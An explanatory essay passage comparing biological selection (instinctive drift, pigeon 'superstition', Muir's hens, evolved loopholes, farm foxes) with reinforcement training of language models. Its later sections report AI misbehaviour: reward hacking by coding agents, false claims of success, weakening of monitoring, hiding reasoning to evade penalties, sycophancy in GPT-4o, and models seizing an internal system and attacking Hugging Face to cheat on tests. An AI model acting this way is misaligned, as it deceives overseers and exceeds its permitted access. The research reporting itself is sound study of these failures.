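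In one display, a pig had to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank and got food after every four or five. Pigs learned this quickly and at first did it eagerly. Over weeks or months they slowed down because they kept dropping each coin, pushing it along the ground with their snouts and tossing it in the air. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet and did not earn enough food in a day. Making the pig hungrier made the problem worse. A raccoon with a similar task rubbed its two coins together for minutes at a time and dipped them into the box without letting go.

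Pigs root for food, and raccoons rub and wash theirs, perhaps to remove the shells of crayfish. Once the animals had to handle an object to get food, they began to treat the object as food, even though this delayed their meal. The Brelands called this *instinctive drift*.

Although food eventually followed the rooting, the reward favoured not rooting, because a pig that carried its coins straight to the bank would have eaten sooner. Another of the Brelands' cases is harder to explain by reward. Chickens had learned to pull a loop that swung a toy baseball bat, while a cage kept them off the playing field. When the Brelands removed the cage to take photographs, the chickens chased the ball all over the field and pecked at it. They had never had access to the ball before, so no reward could have taught them to chase it.

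In the Price equation, this kind of change belongs to the second term, which can outweigh selection. The Brelands' evidence is informal, however. They chose their examples from a large stock of failures and gave few counts, so their paper does not show how often drift occurs. In one display, only about 20% of the chickens seized the toy capsules they were supposed to knock towards the customer.

### Superstitious pigeons

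When a habit appears in training and does not disadvantage the animal, it is harder to tell whether the reward produced it. The best-known case began with an experiment that rewarded animals regardless of their behaviour.

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who developed operant conditioning, describes putting hungry pigeons in a cage where a clock delivered food every 15 seconds, whatever the birds were doing. Six of the eight birds developed a clear habit. One turned anticlockwise, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums. Skinner thought it was obvious that each bird did more of whatever it happened to be doing when the food came, which made it more likely to be doing the same thing when food came again. He compared this to a card player's rituals for changing their luck.

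On this account, the habits are accidents that the reward preserved, so different birds should develop different ones. The psychologists Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, tested this by recording what pigeons did in each second between meals. They fed four birds regardless of behaviour, either every 12 seconds or at varying intervals that averaged eight seconds. All four eventually developed the same habit of pecking at the wall around the food opening in the seconds before food arrived.

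How the pecking began is the strongest evidence against Skinner's account. In the first sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the food opening. Food arrived during this behaviour more often than during any other, so accidental reward should have strengthened it. Instead, it stopped abruptly and pecking replaced it. One bird first pecked in its eighth session. Soon after each meal, when no more food was due, the birds also turned in circles, flapped their wings or did other things that rarely coincided with food. Staddon and Simmelhag suspected that some of Skinner's "superstitions" were of this kind.

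They concluded that learning involves one process that generates behaviour and another that selects from it. In their view, reward only selects, eliminating the less successful behaviours and creating none. If food does not depend on what the bird does, reward selects nothing, and the resulting behaviour must reflect what pigeons do when they expect food. They argued that crediting accidental reward would be like breeding white mice for 20 generations without regard to colour and then attributing their whiteness to "accidental selection".

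The argument held up better than the finding that pigeons peck the wall. In *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, Timberlake and Lucas (1985) fed four pigeons every 15 seconds and never saw them peck it. All four behaved in almost the same way, circling away after a meal and then returning to the wall with the food opening, where they bobbed their heads, stepped from side to side and bumped the wall with their breasts. In further experiments, pecking sometimes appeared in certain strains of pigeon and after longer training. When the researchers moved the food opening to the middle of the floor of a large chamber, the birds circled it as if foraging on the ground. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that regular food brings out parts of a pigeon's natural feeding behaviour, and that the surroundings help determine which parts.

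This explains the similarity between birds better than accident does. Skinner never accepted the revision. In a passage in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection*, he is "quite sure" of the original observation, which he had repeated many times in lectures. One detail of the 1948 paper also supports him. A bird that had learned to hop from side to side stopped after a long period without food, and when regular feeding resumed, it began walking about the cage instead. Chance may well affect which of its inclinations a pigeon acts on, but the later experiments leave chance little role in creating those inclinations.

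### Random rewards for language models

Researchers have since run something close to Skinner's experiment on language models. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with several rewards that had little or nothing to do with being right. They tested it on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, on which it scored 49.4% before training. The changes after 300 steps were:

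| What earned the reward | Change in score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The answer the original model gave most often | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Nothing (each answer had a 50% chance of a reward) | +21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required box | +13.8 |

The wrong answers came from the model's most common mistakes. Shao and colleagues suggest that rewarding them still helped because many were close to correct and followed from mostly sound reasoning. That can't explain the effect of the random reward, which carried no information.

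They traced much of the gain to a habit they call *code reasoning*. Before training, 65% of the model's answers included a Python program, although the model could not run it and instead wrote a predicted output. These answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Most of the rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% within 15 steps, and the random reward raised it more slowly to about 96%. Across the rewards, an average of 58% of the improvement came from problems where the model switched from words to code.

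This is only a correlation, so the researchers tested the habit by changing it. Forcing every answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the score by 15 points without any training. When they withheld the reward from answers that contained Python, rewarding answers for including the box no longer helped. Rewarding wrong answers still helped, so code cannot be the only habit involved.

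#### How a random reward can have a direction

Random rewards should cancel out. The algorithm, GRPO, compares each reward with the group average, as in DeepSeek's run, so the average push on any habit is zero. If most of the rewarded answers happened to be right, most of the penalised answers were right too, so that doesn't explain why random rewards helped.

Clipping, one part of GRPO, upsets this balance. To keep updates small, the algorithm stops pushing a token's probability further in the same direction once it has moved by more than a set proportion, often 20%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) works through the consequences. For a token with a probability of 50%, the limits are 40% and 60%. Above 60%, the algorithm ignores rewards that would raise the probability further but still applies penalties that lower it. Below 40%, it ignores penalties but still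 applies rewards, so clipping pulls the probability back from both sides.

For a token with a probability of 85%, the upper limit is 102%, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit can take effect, and it pushes the probability back up. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already strongly favours.

Shao and colleagues tested this by removing the clipping. Random rewards then produced no reliable gain, and performance rose or fell by chance from run to run. The first version of *Spurious Rewards* left the exact mechanism open, but the 2026 revision attributes the gains to clipping. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly describes clipped training with random rewards as mainly changing the model's entropy (how widely it spreads probability over possible outputs) rather than teaching it anything from the reward.

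#### Models on which it failed

The spurious rewards mostly had no effect on Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute's OLMo models, or made them worse. The training method was the same, so the difference must come from the models. Llama and the base version of OLMo never wrote code for these problems before training, and training did not make them start.

The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B is a useful comparison because it is from the same family as the mathematics model and is the same size. It wrote code in 92% of its answers, but was right only 40% of the time with code, compared with 62% without. Rewarding correct answers made it write less code, and so did rewarding wrong ones, whereas the same rewards made the mathematics model write more. Almost all of the general-purpose model's improvement came from problems where it switched from code to words.

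#### Whether the test questions had leaked

Wu and colleagues offer another explanation of the gains on MATH-500, which is that Qwen had seen the questions in pretraining. They gave models the first 60% of each question and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete questions correctly. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, Qwen's rate of exact completion fell to zero. It is hard to see how Qwen could have completed so many MATH-500 questions exactly without having seen them before.

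Wu and colleagues then generated long arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these problems, only accurate rewards steadily improved performance. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones quickly ruined the model's performance. They infer that spurious rewards had led Qwen to retrieve memorised answers rather than to reason better.

The evidence for leakage is strong, but the arithmetic test does not fully separate leakage from other explanations. Its chains of sums with long decimal answers are new, but they also differ from MATH-500 in other ways, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. Results from Shao and colleagues also suggest leakage. On a 2025 competition written after the models' training data ended, the rewards other than the one for correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.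 *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) locates the layers of the network involved in retrieving memorised answers. But its tests count questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what is in dispute.

Some of the gain may simply be recovered performance. Qwen's base models score much worse when the question is in chat format, and Wu and colleagues found that training largely recovered what the model could already do without that format. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's team reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the score by 19.4 points without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that before anyone claims improved reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model given a few worked examples in its prompt.

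These explanations differ on how much mathematics the model learned, which matters a great deal when comparing training methods. Under each explanation, the improvement came from something already in the model before reward training began, whether code reasoning, memorised answers or the ability to answer in a different format.

### What a system's prior predicts

If the prior matters this much, the same reward should produce different unintended behaviours in different base models. The two Qwen models are direct evidence for this, and the pigeons suggest that it holds for animals too. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty also implies it, because the formula multiplies the reference model's initial odds. The differences could be large, since pretraining supplies whole personas as well as single habits. A developer who finds that a reward works well on one model therefore has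 limited grounds to expect it to work well on the next, particularly if the pretraining data has changed. *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing training methods on several families of models and including a run with random rewards as a control. The control would also help to distinguish unwanted habits caused by the reward from those the training process amplifies by itself.

It also follows that some behaviours that would earn a high reward never appear, because the system never tries them. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small general-purpose model, never wrote code unprompted, and training did not change that. Yet its score rose from 3% to 13% when Shao and colleagues forced its answers to begin with the sentence about Python. Changing a prompt can affect Qwen models in odd ways, so the code may not explain the whole gain, but training probably missed a behaviour that would have earned more reward.

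A model also can't learn an unwanted behaviour that it never tries. If a reward has a loophole that the model never finds, the model won't learn to exploit it, as has happened in some experiments on reward hacking. A clean training run is therefore weak evidence that the reward is sound. The behaviour may still appear with a longer run, more answers per question, a base model with a wider repertoire, or unrelated training that makes it more likely. In Lenski's experiment, none of the twelve bacterial populations could eat citrate at generation 30,000, but one later evolved the ability in the same broth.

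## Behaviours that the measure rewards by mistake

When a system tries something that exploits a flaw in its measure, feedback spreads the behaviour as readily as any other. The equations for selection and training include only the size of an advantage in score, not the reason for it. Reward hacking involves selection *for* the unwanted behaviour, in Sober's sense, because the behaviour itself earns the score.

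In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could walk. They were made of connected blocks, with a simple neural network driving the joints. Sims used a creature's average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds as the fitness function. He hoped for legs or a snake-like crawl, but the creatures became tall and rigid and scored well by falling over. Some also turned a somersault, which carried them further. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes the result among 32 anecdotes from people who work with evolving programs.

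Speed is a good measure of how well creatures move when they push themselves along. But a tower also scores well, because it covers ground quickly as it topples. Selection copies the highest scorers regardless of how they move, and variation makes some of the copies taller still, so the towers came to outscore the crawlers and replaced them. Lehman and colleagues note that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the intended task, and growing taller is simpler than coordinating several legs.

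This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) states it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The adage covers failures of very different severity. Suppose a score equals true quality plus random error, and both follow bell curves of equal width. Candidates who score two points above average will then be, on average, only one point better in quality, because the other point is luck. Stricter selection still brings better candidates. The failure is worse when the link between score and quality breaks down outside the range where it was observed, since quality may then fall as the score rises. Sims's creatures, for example, got higher scores by falling faster, which brought them no closer to walking.

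### Loopholes in digital evolution

Peter Krcah used a different simulator to try to breed creatures that jump. The first fitness function was the greatest height reached by a creature's centre of gravity, and some creatures scored well by being tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored the greatest height reached by the block that started nearest the ground, which seemed to require a real jump. Some creatures evolved a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. Instead of jumping, they kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air and improved scores almost tenfold.

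GenProg repairs faulty computer programs by evolving their code, and its fitness function is the number of tests that a version passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a broken sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed because it had no items out of order. In another project, the tests compared a program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One version deleted the files. With no answers to compare against, the test code gave perfect scores to that version and the rest of the population, although all of them were still broken.

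Charles Ofria studied programs that copy themselves, and wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy faster because this would obscure another effect. Whenever a program mutated, his system measured its copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates in the main population later rose anyway. The test always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. They therefore passed the test and copied themselves at full speed outside it.

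Lehman and colleagues chose their anecdotes from 90 submissions, partly because they were surprising. The collection therefore shows how varied such failures are, but not how often they occur.

### Muir's laying hens

Animal breeders face a similar problem when an animal can improve its own score by harming others. A hen's egg count is a sensible measure if the hen lives alone. In a shared cage, a hen may also do well by driving others away from food, so breeding from the best individual layers can favour aggressive birds, whose daughters are then housed together.

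*The Impact of Early-Life Cecal Microbiota Transplantation on Social Stress* reports that more than 20 years of selection raised egg production in the commercial strain Dekalb XL. Over the same period, deaths from aggression and pecking among hens with untrimmed beaks rose about tenfold. The rise alone does not show which part of the breeding programme caused it.

An experiment on quail by the geneticist William Muir is better evidence of cause. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects*, a review, describes how Muir kept the birds in groups of 16 and bred two lines for body weight at six weeks. He chose one line's parents only for their genes' estimated effect on their own weight, and the other line's parents also for the estimated effect on cagemates. The birds had to compete for limited access to food. According to *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding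 regime*, the line that took cagemates into account gained about half a gram per hatch over 23 hatches. The other line gained nothing, and its deaths rose by about one every three hatches. In the Price equation, choosing heavy parents made the covariance positive, but their offspring grew up among more competitive birds, and the second term cancelled the gain.

Muir had earlier tried scoring hens by the whole cage. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes a line of White Leghorns that began in 1982. Muir housed the daughters of each cock together, nine to a cage, and kept or rejected each family as a group. A hen that killed a sister lowered the score of a group that shared many of her genes, so selection no longer favoured aggression.

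| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average survival in a year | 169 days | 348 days |
| Eggs per 100 days of a hen's life | 52 | 68 |
| Eggs per hen originally housed | 91 | 237 |

The last row includes hens that died during the year. Survival time doubled, while the rate of laying rose by about 30%, so most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer.

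Muir did not breed a competing line from the best individual layers, and kept the unselected hens in single cages, where 9.1% died. The experiment shows that selecting whole cages can work, but not how much worse individual selection would have done. Some of the fall in deaths may have come from changes in conditions, because cannibalism among hens is very sensitive to crowding, light and climate. In the seventh generation, however, a direct comparison in shared cages found that the selected hens had better plumage than both unselected and commercial hens, which suggests they pecked one another less.

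### Over-optimised reward models

A reward model's estimate of what people prefer is least accurate for answers unlike those in its training data. In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured the effects of optimizing a model too strongly for such an estimate.

Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons between answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which the optimisation never used. Some runs used reinforcement learning, and others used best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the one the proxy scores highest is selected.

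In both cases the gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and R is the gain in gold score, the curves are:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α gives the early rate of improvement and β determines how quickly the proxy becomes unreliable. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Anyone watching only the proxy score would see it keep rising. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results with n up to 60,000.

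Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. The penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings. Errors that followed a bell curve would not by themselves make the gold score fall, so either the errors had another distribution or the proxies were systematically wrong about the unusual answers that optimisation produced.

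Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that these methods also over-optimise, and that the formula for reinforcement learning fits them well. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues had no clear formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their simplified model, the largest possible gain in true quality is roughly

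σ√(2 · min{K, log(pM)})

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true quality among answers, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of K and log(pM) sets the limit. Once K exceeds log(pM), moving the model further brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. Extra data helps very slowly, because it enters through a logarithm. Where data is the limit, doubling the gain from 1,000 relevant comparisons would take about a trillion. The formula's dependence on data closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, but these again used a large reward model in place of people.

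### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

In late April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, attributes the sycophancy of a GPT‑4o update to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published three days later, gives more detail. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways of using people's feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy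 in check".

Changing the weights of two signals can reverse the direction of selection even if neither signal changes. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 lower than a frank one, while the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 higher. With weights of 90% and 10%, the flattering answer scores 0.22 lower overall. With weights of 60% and 40%, it scores 0.02 higher, so training that used to suppress flattery starts to promote it.

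OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. The model did well on the standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The company also gave the model to a small number of ChatGPT users, who seemed to like it. This trial relied on ratings, preferences and usage, so it had much the same weakness as the new reward. Both favoured answers that please someone at the time. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

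The release finished on Friday 25 April. After seeing how the model behaved, OpenAI changed its standing instructions on Sunday and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, so it is unclear how much that signal contributed.

### Coding agents in 2026

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands. Developers often score these agents on whether their code passes tests, so the agents can exploit the tests in some of the same ways GenProg could, and in many more.

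The frequency of reward hacking is hard to measure, and a count based on high scores alone would miss failed attempts. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, first looked for suspiciously high scores from OpenAI's o3. Its staff then read every run in three groups of tasks and found many more attempts, because many had failed.

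Measured rates also vary with the task. Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with available shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the code that evaluates the work. The models took shortcuts at rates from 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 13.9% (DeepSeek's R1-Zero). Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested models in eight settings, five of which did not involve coding. Every model exploited its instructions or scoring at a non-negligible rate in most of the settings, and using reinforcement learning to train models to reason raised the rate substantially.

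Models reward hack more often when they cannot succeed honestly. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for its April 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model hacked 37.5% of the time on coding problems designed to be impossible, compared with 45% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. An instruction not to hack reduced the rate to 20% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. Such instructions do not always help. In a 2025 METR test, the rate fell only from 80% to 70% when the prompt asked the model not to reward hack, and rose to 95% when it asked for methods that the task's designer probably intended.

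Agents can also pass published benchmarks by looking up solutions, which may already be online. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a June study by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Another model reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on a set of programming problems, and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution instead of working it out. On a related benchmark, Cursor found that a stricter set-up reduced the model's pass rate from 91% to 82%. Cursor's own model had the study's largest drop on the first set of problems, which makes it less likely that the company designed the comparison to flatter its product.

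Hacking can also make a model's abilities hard to measure. METR estimates how long a task can take a person before a model's chance of completing it falls to 50%. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR's estimate for this model was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. METR considered neither figure reliable.

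The closest figures for ordinary use come from the research organisation Transluce. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined nearly 5,000 public coding sessions and found severe false or misleading claims of success in 1.8%. In 1.9%, the agent seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission. In about 3,600 of Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.1% and zero. These behaviours overlap with reward hacking but are not identical to it, because most users do not give an agent a formal score.

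Results differ on whether more capable models hack more. Cursor found more hacking in newer models, except for OpenAI's GPT models, while Mythos Preview hacked less than its predecessors in Anthropic's tests. Rogero's review also includes a study in which more capable models hacked less. Task difficulty may partly explain the disagreement, because a stronger model has less need to cheat on an easy task but can find more ways to cheat on a hard one.

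### Whether these are just bugs

Many of the cases from digital evolution can fairly be described as bugs in the score, which a better score would fix. A careful tester would have checked that GenProg's sorted list contained the original numbers. In another case, researchers wanted networks to learn which foods were poisonous, but always presented food and poison alternately. The networks evolved to alternate between eating and not eating, and presenting the items in random order solved the problem.

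Other loopholes would have been much harder to predict. An evolutionary algorithm playing the video game Q*bert found a sequence of moves that kept the first level from ending while points piled up. It scored nearly a million points, compared with a previous best of about 24,000 for such programs. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug after decades of play. Lehman and colleagues warn that people overestimate how predictable a result was once they know it. Even a foreseen problem can reach users, as when OpenAI discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o but had no release test for it.

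Patching a loophole sometimes works, as when Sims removed the advantage of falling by giving each creature time to settle before measuring its speed. But when a patch removes the highest-scoring behaviour, the next highest takes its place, and that may be another loophole. After Krcah revised the score, evolution produced somersaulting poles instead of static towers. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the first result put every atom at the same point. After the physicists corrected their model, evolution produced an arrangement that broke another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

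Ofria first varied the inputs in the test so that they matched the normal environment. The programs then evolved to randomly perform or skip the tasks that sped up copying. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could still copy itself faster afterwards. The patch that finally worked tracked copying rates in the main population and deleted any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors, so doing well in a separate test no longer helped.

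Language-model agents can find ways round a patch within a single task. Rogero reports that when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, the agents tried other commands. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its models had taken control of an internal software system during training. It removed their access and fixed the flaws, but within days the models had found another way to communicate through the system. They then reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests. Patches that rely on detecting bad behaviour can also fail because penalising models for reasoning openly about hacking can lead them to hide the reasoning and keep hacking, much as Ofria's programs passed the test by behaving differently in it. Learning to reward-hack can also make a model misbehave in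 other situations.

Calling reward hacking a bug is least accurate when the reward is learned. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, every label correctly recorded which answer the gold model preferred, yet optimisation against the proxies eventually made the answers worse. The proxies had been trained on a limited number of examples, and there was no faulty line of code to repair. Aouad and colleagues also cite a mathematical result by Skalse and colleagues (2022) on "unhackable" rewards, which can never rise while the true reward falls. Apart from trivial cases, an unhackable reward must rank all policies in the same order as the true reward. A patched reward may be safe for the behaviours that a system currently produces, but by this standard some policy could exploit almost any error that remains.

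## Behaviours carried along with rewarded ones

A behaviour that adds nothing to the score can also become common if it occurs alongside something that does. In Sober's toy, the green balls reached the bottom only because they were small. Biologists can calculate how much selection on one trait will change another, and they have argued for decades about how to recognise a trait that spread this way. Both the calculation and the argument apply to language models, because training often reinforces every part of a high-scoring answer.

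### Selection on two traits

The evolutionary biologist Russell Lande published the key equation in 1979. Four years later, Lande and Stevan Arnold showed how to measure selection on several linked traits in wild populations. Arnold (1983), in *Morphology, Performance and Fitness*, writes the equation as:

Δz = Gβ

Here Δz lists the change in each trait's average over one generation. The selection gradient, β, lists the direct effect of each trait on relative fitness when the other traits stay the same. G is a table of genetic variances and covariances, which describe how much inherited variation each trait has and how far the traits vary together. For two traits, the equation becomes:

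Δz₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

Δz₂ = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂

Suppose a farmer breeds cows for milk yield, and the genes that raise yield also tend to make cows slightly nervous. In suitable units, each trait has a genetic variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.3. If the farmer selects for yield with a strength of 0.5 and ignores nervousness, β is (0.5, 0). Each generation, yield rises by 0.5 and nervousness rises by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Breeders call the rise in nervousness a correlated response.

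The farmer may then start to mark down nervous cows:

| Penalty on nervousness | Change in yield | Change in nervousness |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.50 | +0.15 |
| 0.10 | +0.47 | +0.05 |
| 0.15 | +0.455 | 0 |

With a penalty of 0.1, the farmer selects against nervous cows, but the herd still becomes more nervous. Holding nervousness steady requires a penalty of 0.15, which reduces the gain in yield by 9%. A developer who mildly penalises a model's unwanted habit may see the same pattern. If the habit keeps growing, the penalty may be working but too weak to offset the increase caused by rewarding the other behaviour.

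Arnold later used the equation on garter snakes in California. Inland snakes had about 16 more body vertebrae and about 10 more tail vertebrae than coastal snakes. In *Selection on multiple characters*, Holsinger (2017) calculates that direct selection on the body accounts for 91% of the difference in body vertebrae, but direct selection on the tail accounts for only 51% of the difference in tail vertebrae. The rest of the tail difference came along with the change in the body. The calculation assumes that G stayed constant and that selection, not chance, caused the differences.

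Simply comparing survivors with the rest can give the wrong idea of which traits selection favoured. After a storm, Arnold collected 94 shield bugs on the shore of Lake Michigan, 39 of them alive. Among bugs with the same wing size, those with larger thoraxes were more likely to survive. The survivors still had slightly smaller thoraxes than average, because large thoraxes tended to come with large wings, which were a serious disadvantage in the storm. Lande and Arnold separated the two effects with multiple regression, which estimates the effect of each trait while holding the others constant. Researchers can analyse a reward model's scores in the same way, but regression can only separate features that someone has measured.

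### Hitchhiking genes

Genetic covariance has two main sources. In pleiotropy, one gene affects several traits. In linkage, different genes affect the traits but are close together on a chromosome, so offspring tend to inherit them together.

A useful new mutation first appears on one chromosome, next to whatever versions of other genes happen to be there. As the mutation spreads, those versions spread with it, even if they are useless or mildly harmful. This effect of linkage is called hitchhiking. The association weakens because animals shuffle segments between paired chromosomes when they make eggs and sperm. If this shuffling separates two genes in 1% of cases each generation, half of the association remains after about 69 generations. For genes on different chromosomes, half of it disappears in one generation. Bacteria such as Lenski's copy their whole genome when they divide, so a useful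 mutation carries along every other mutation in the cell.

Genetic shuffling can separate traits that depend on different genes, but not traits that depend on the same gene. A similar distinction probably matters when developers try to remove a habit from a model. If the habit is merely common in good answers, the model can learn to drop it after producing enough good answers without it. If the habit depends on the same weights as the good behaviour, suppressing it may damage that behaviour too.

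### Spandrels

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin gave evolutionary by-products their best-known name, "spandrels", in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). They took the term from St Mark's Basilica in Venice, where a dome rests on rounded arches. A spandrel is the tapering triangular space left where two of these arches meet at a right angle. Putting a dome on arches creates these spaces whether or not anyone has a use for them, but the mosaics in St Mark's fit them so well that a visitor might think the architect planned the arches around the mosaics.

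In their paper, Gould and Lewontin accused their colleagues of dividing animals into separate traits and making up a story about how each one was useful. They were criticizing the idea that selection is responsible for everything about the form of organisms, as Gould explains in *The Pattern of Life's History*, and did not reject natural selection itself.

Few biologists deny that by-products exist. *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels* (Buss, Haselton and colleagues, 1998) lists them as one of the three products of evolution, along with adaptations and random noise. But defenders of adaptive explanations replied that calling a trait a by-product can be as speculative as calling it useful. Anyone who makes the claim should say what the trait is a by-product of, and should test and rule out direct selection for it. Lande and Arnold took a more practical approach. They cited Gould and Lewontin's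 spandrels paper on their first page and offered measurement as "the best alternative to the fabrication of adaptive scenarios", as Svensson recounts in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations* (2023).

It is fair to ask both sides for evidence, and this applies equally to trained models. Somebody has to test the claim that the reward must have favoured a behaviour, as well as the claim that the model just picked it up along the way.

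### The Russian farm foxes

The most famous example of by-products in animal breeding has not held up well to such tests. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began to breed silver foxes, a dark variety of the red fox, for tameness. Darwin had noticed that domesticated species share features such as floppy ears, curly tails and patchy coats, now known as the domestication syndrome. Belyaev suspected that these features were all by-products of selection for tameness. His team started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms, and bred from roughly the tamest tenth of each generation.

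Within six generations of selection for tameness, some foxes licked people's hands, wagged their tails and whined when people left. Within ten years, some also had floppy ears and curly tails. A later theory is that pleiotropy caused these changes, because selection for tameness alters the neural crest, a group of embryonic cells that help to form the adrenal glands, pigment and cartilage.

Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, point out that the foxes were far from wild when Belyaev's experiment began. Their ancestors came from Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers had bred foxes since the 1880s and deliberately selected for white markings. These foxes were already unusually friendly, and a few had floppy ears. In 1928 a fur-trade promoter supplied 65 pairs to Russia. The mitochondrial DNA of all 24 foxes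 sampled from the experiment traced back to Canada.

Lord and colleagues set three conditions for calling a trait a by-product of selection for tameness. It should appear or rise quickly when the selection starts, it should be more common in the selected animals than in unselected ones, and the tamer individuals should be more likely to have it. Most of the traits existed before the experiment, so they fail the first condition unless they rose quickly once it began. The second gives mixed results:

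| Trait | Foxes selected for tameness | Unselected foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White spotting | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% |

Chance could have produced the large differences in spotting and tails. Both populations were small and descended from a few founders, which made them prone to drift, the random change of traits that are only weakly selected. Lord and colleagues found no data on whether the tamer foxes within the selected group were more likely to have spots or curled tails. In rats bred for tameness, white spotting and tameness had separate genetic causes.

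Some changes may follow from tameness in a simpler way. Foxes raise their tails when excited, so a raised tail may just show that a fox is pleased to see someone. The selected foxes also had a longer breeding season, perhaps because they were less stressed in captivity.

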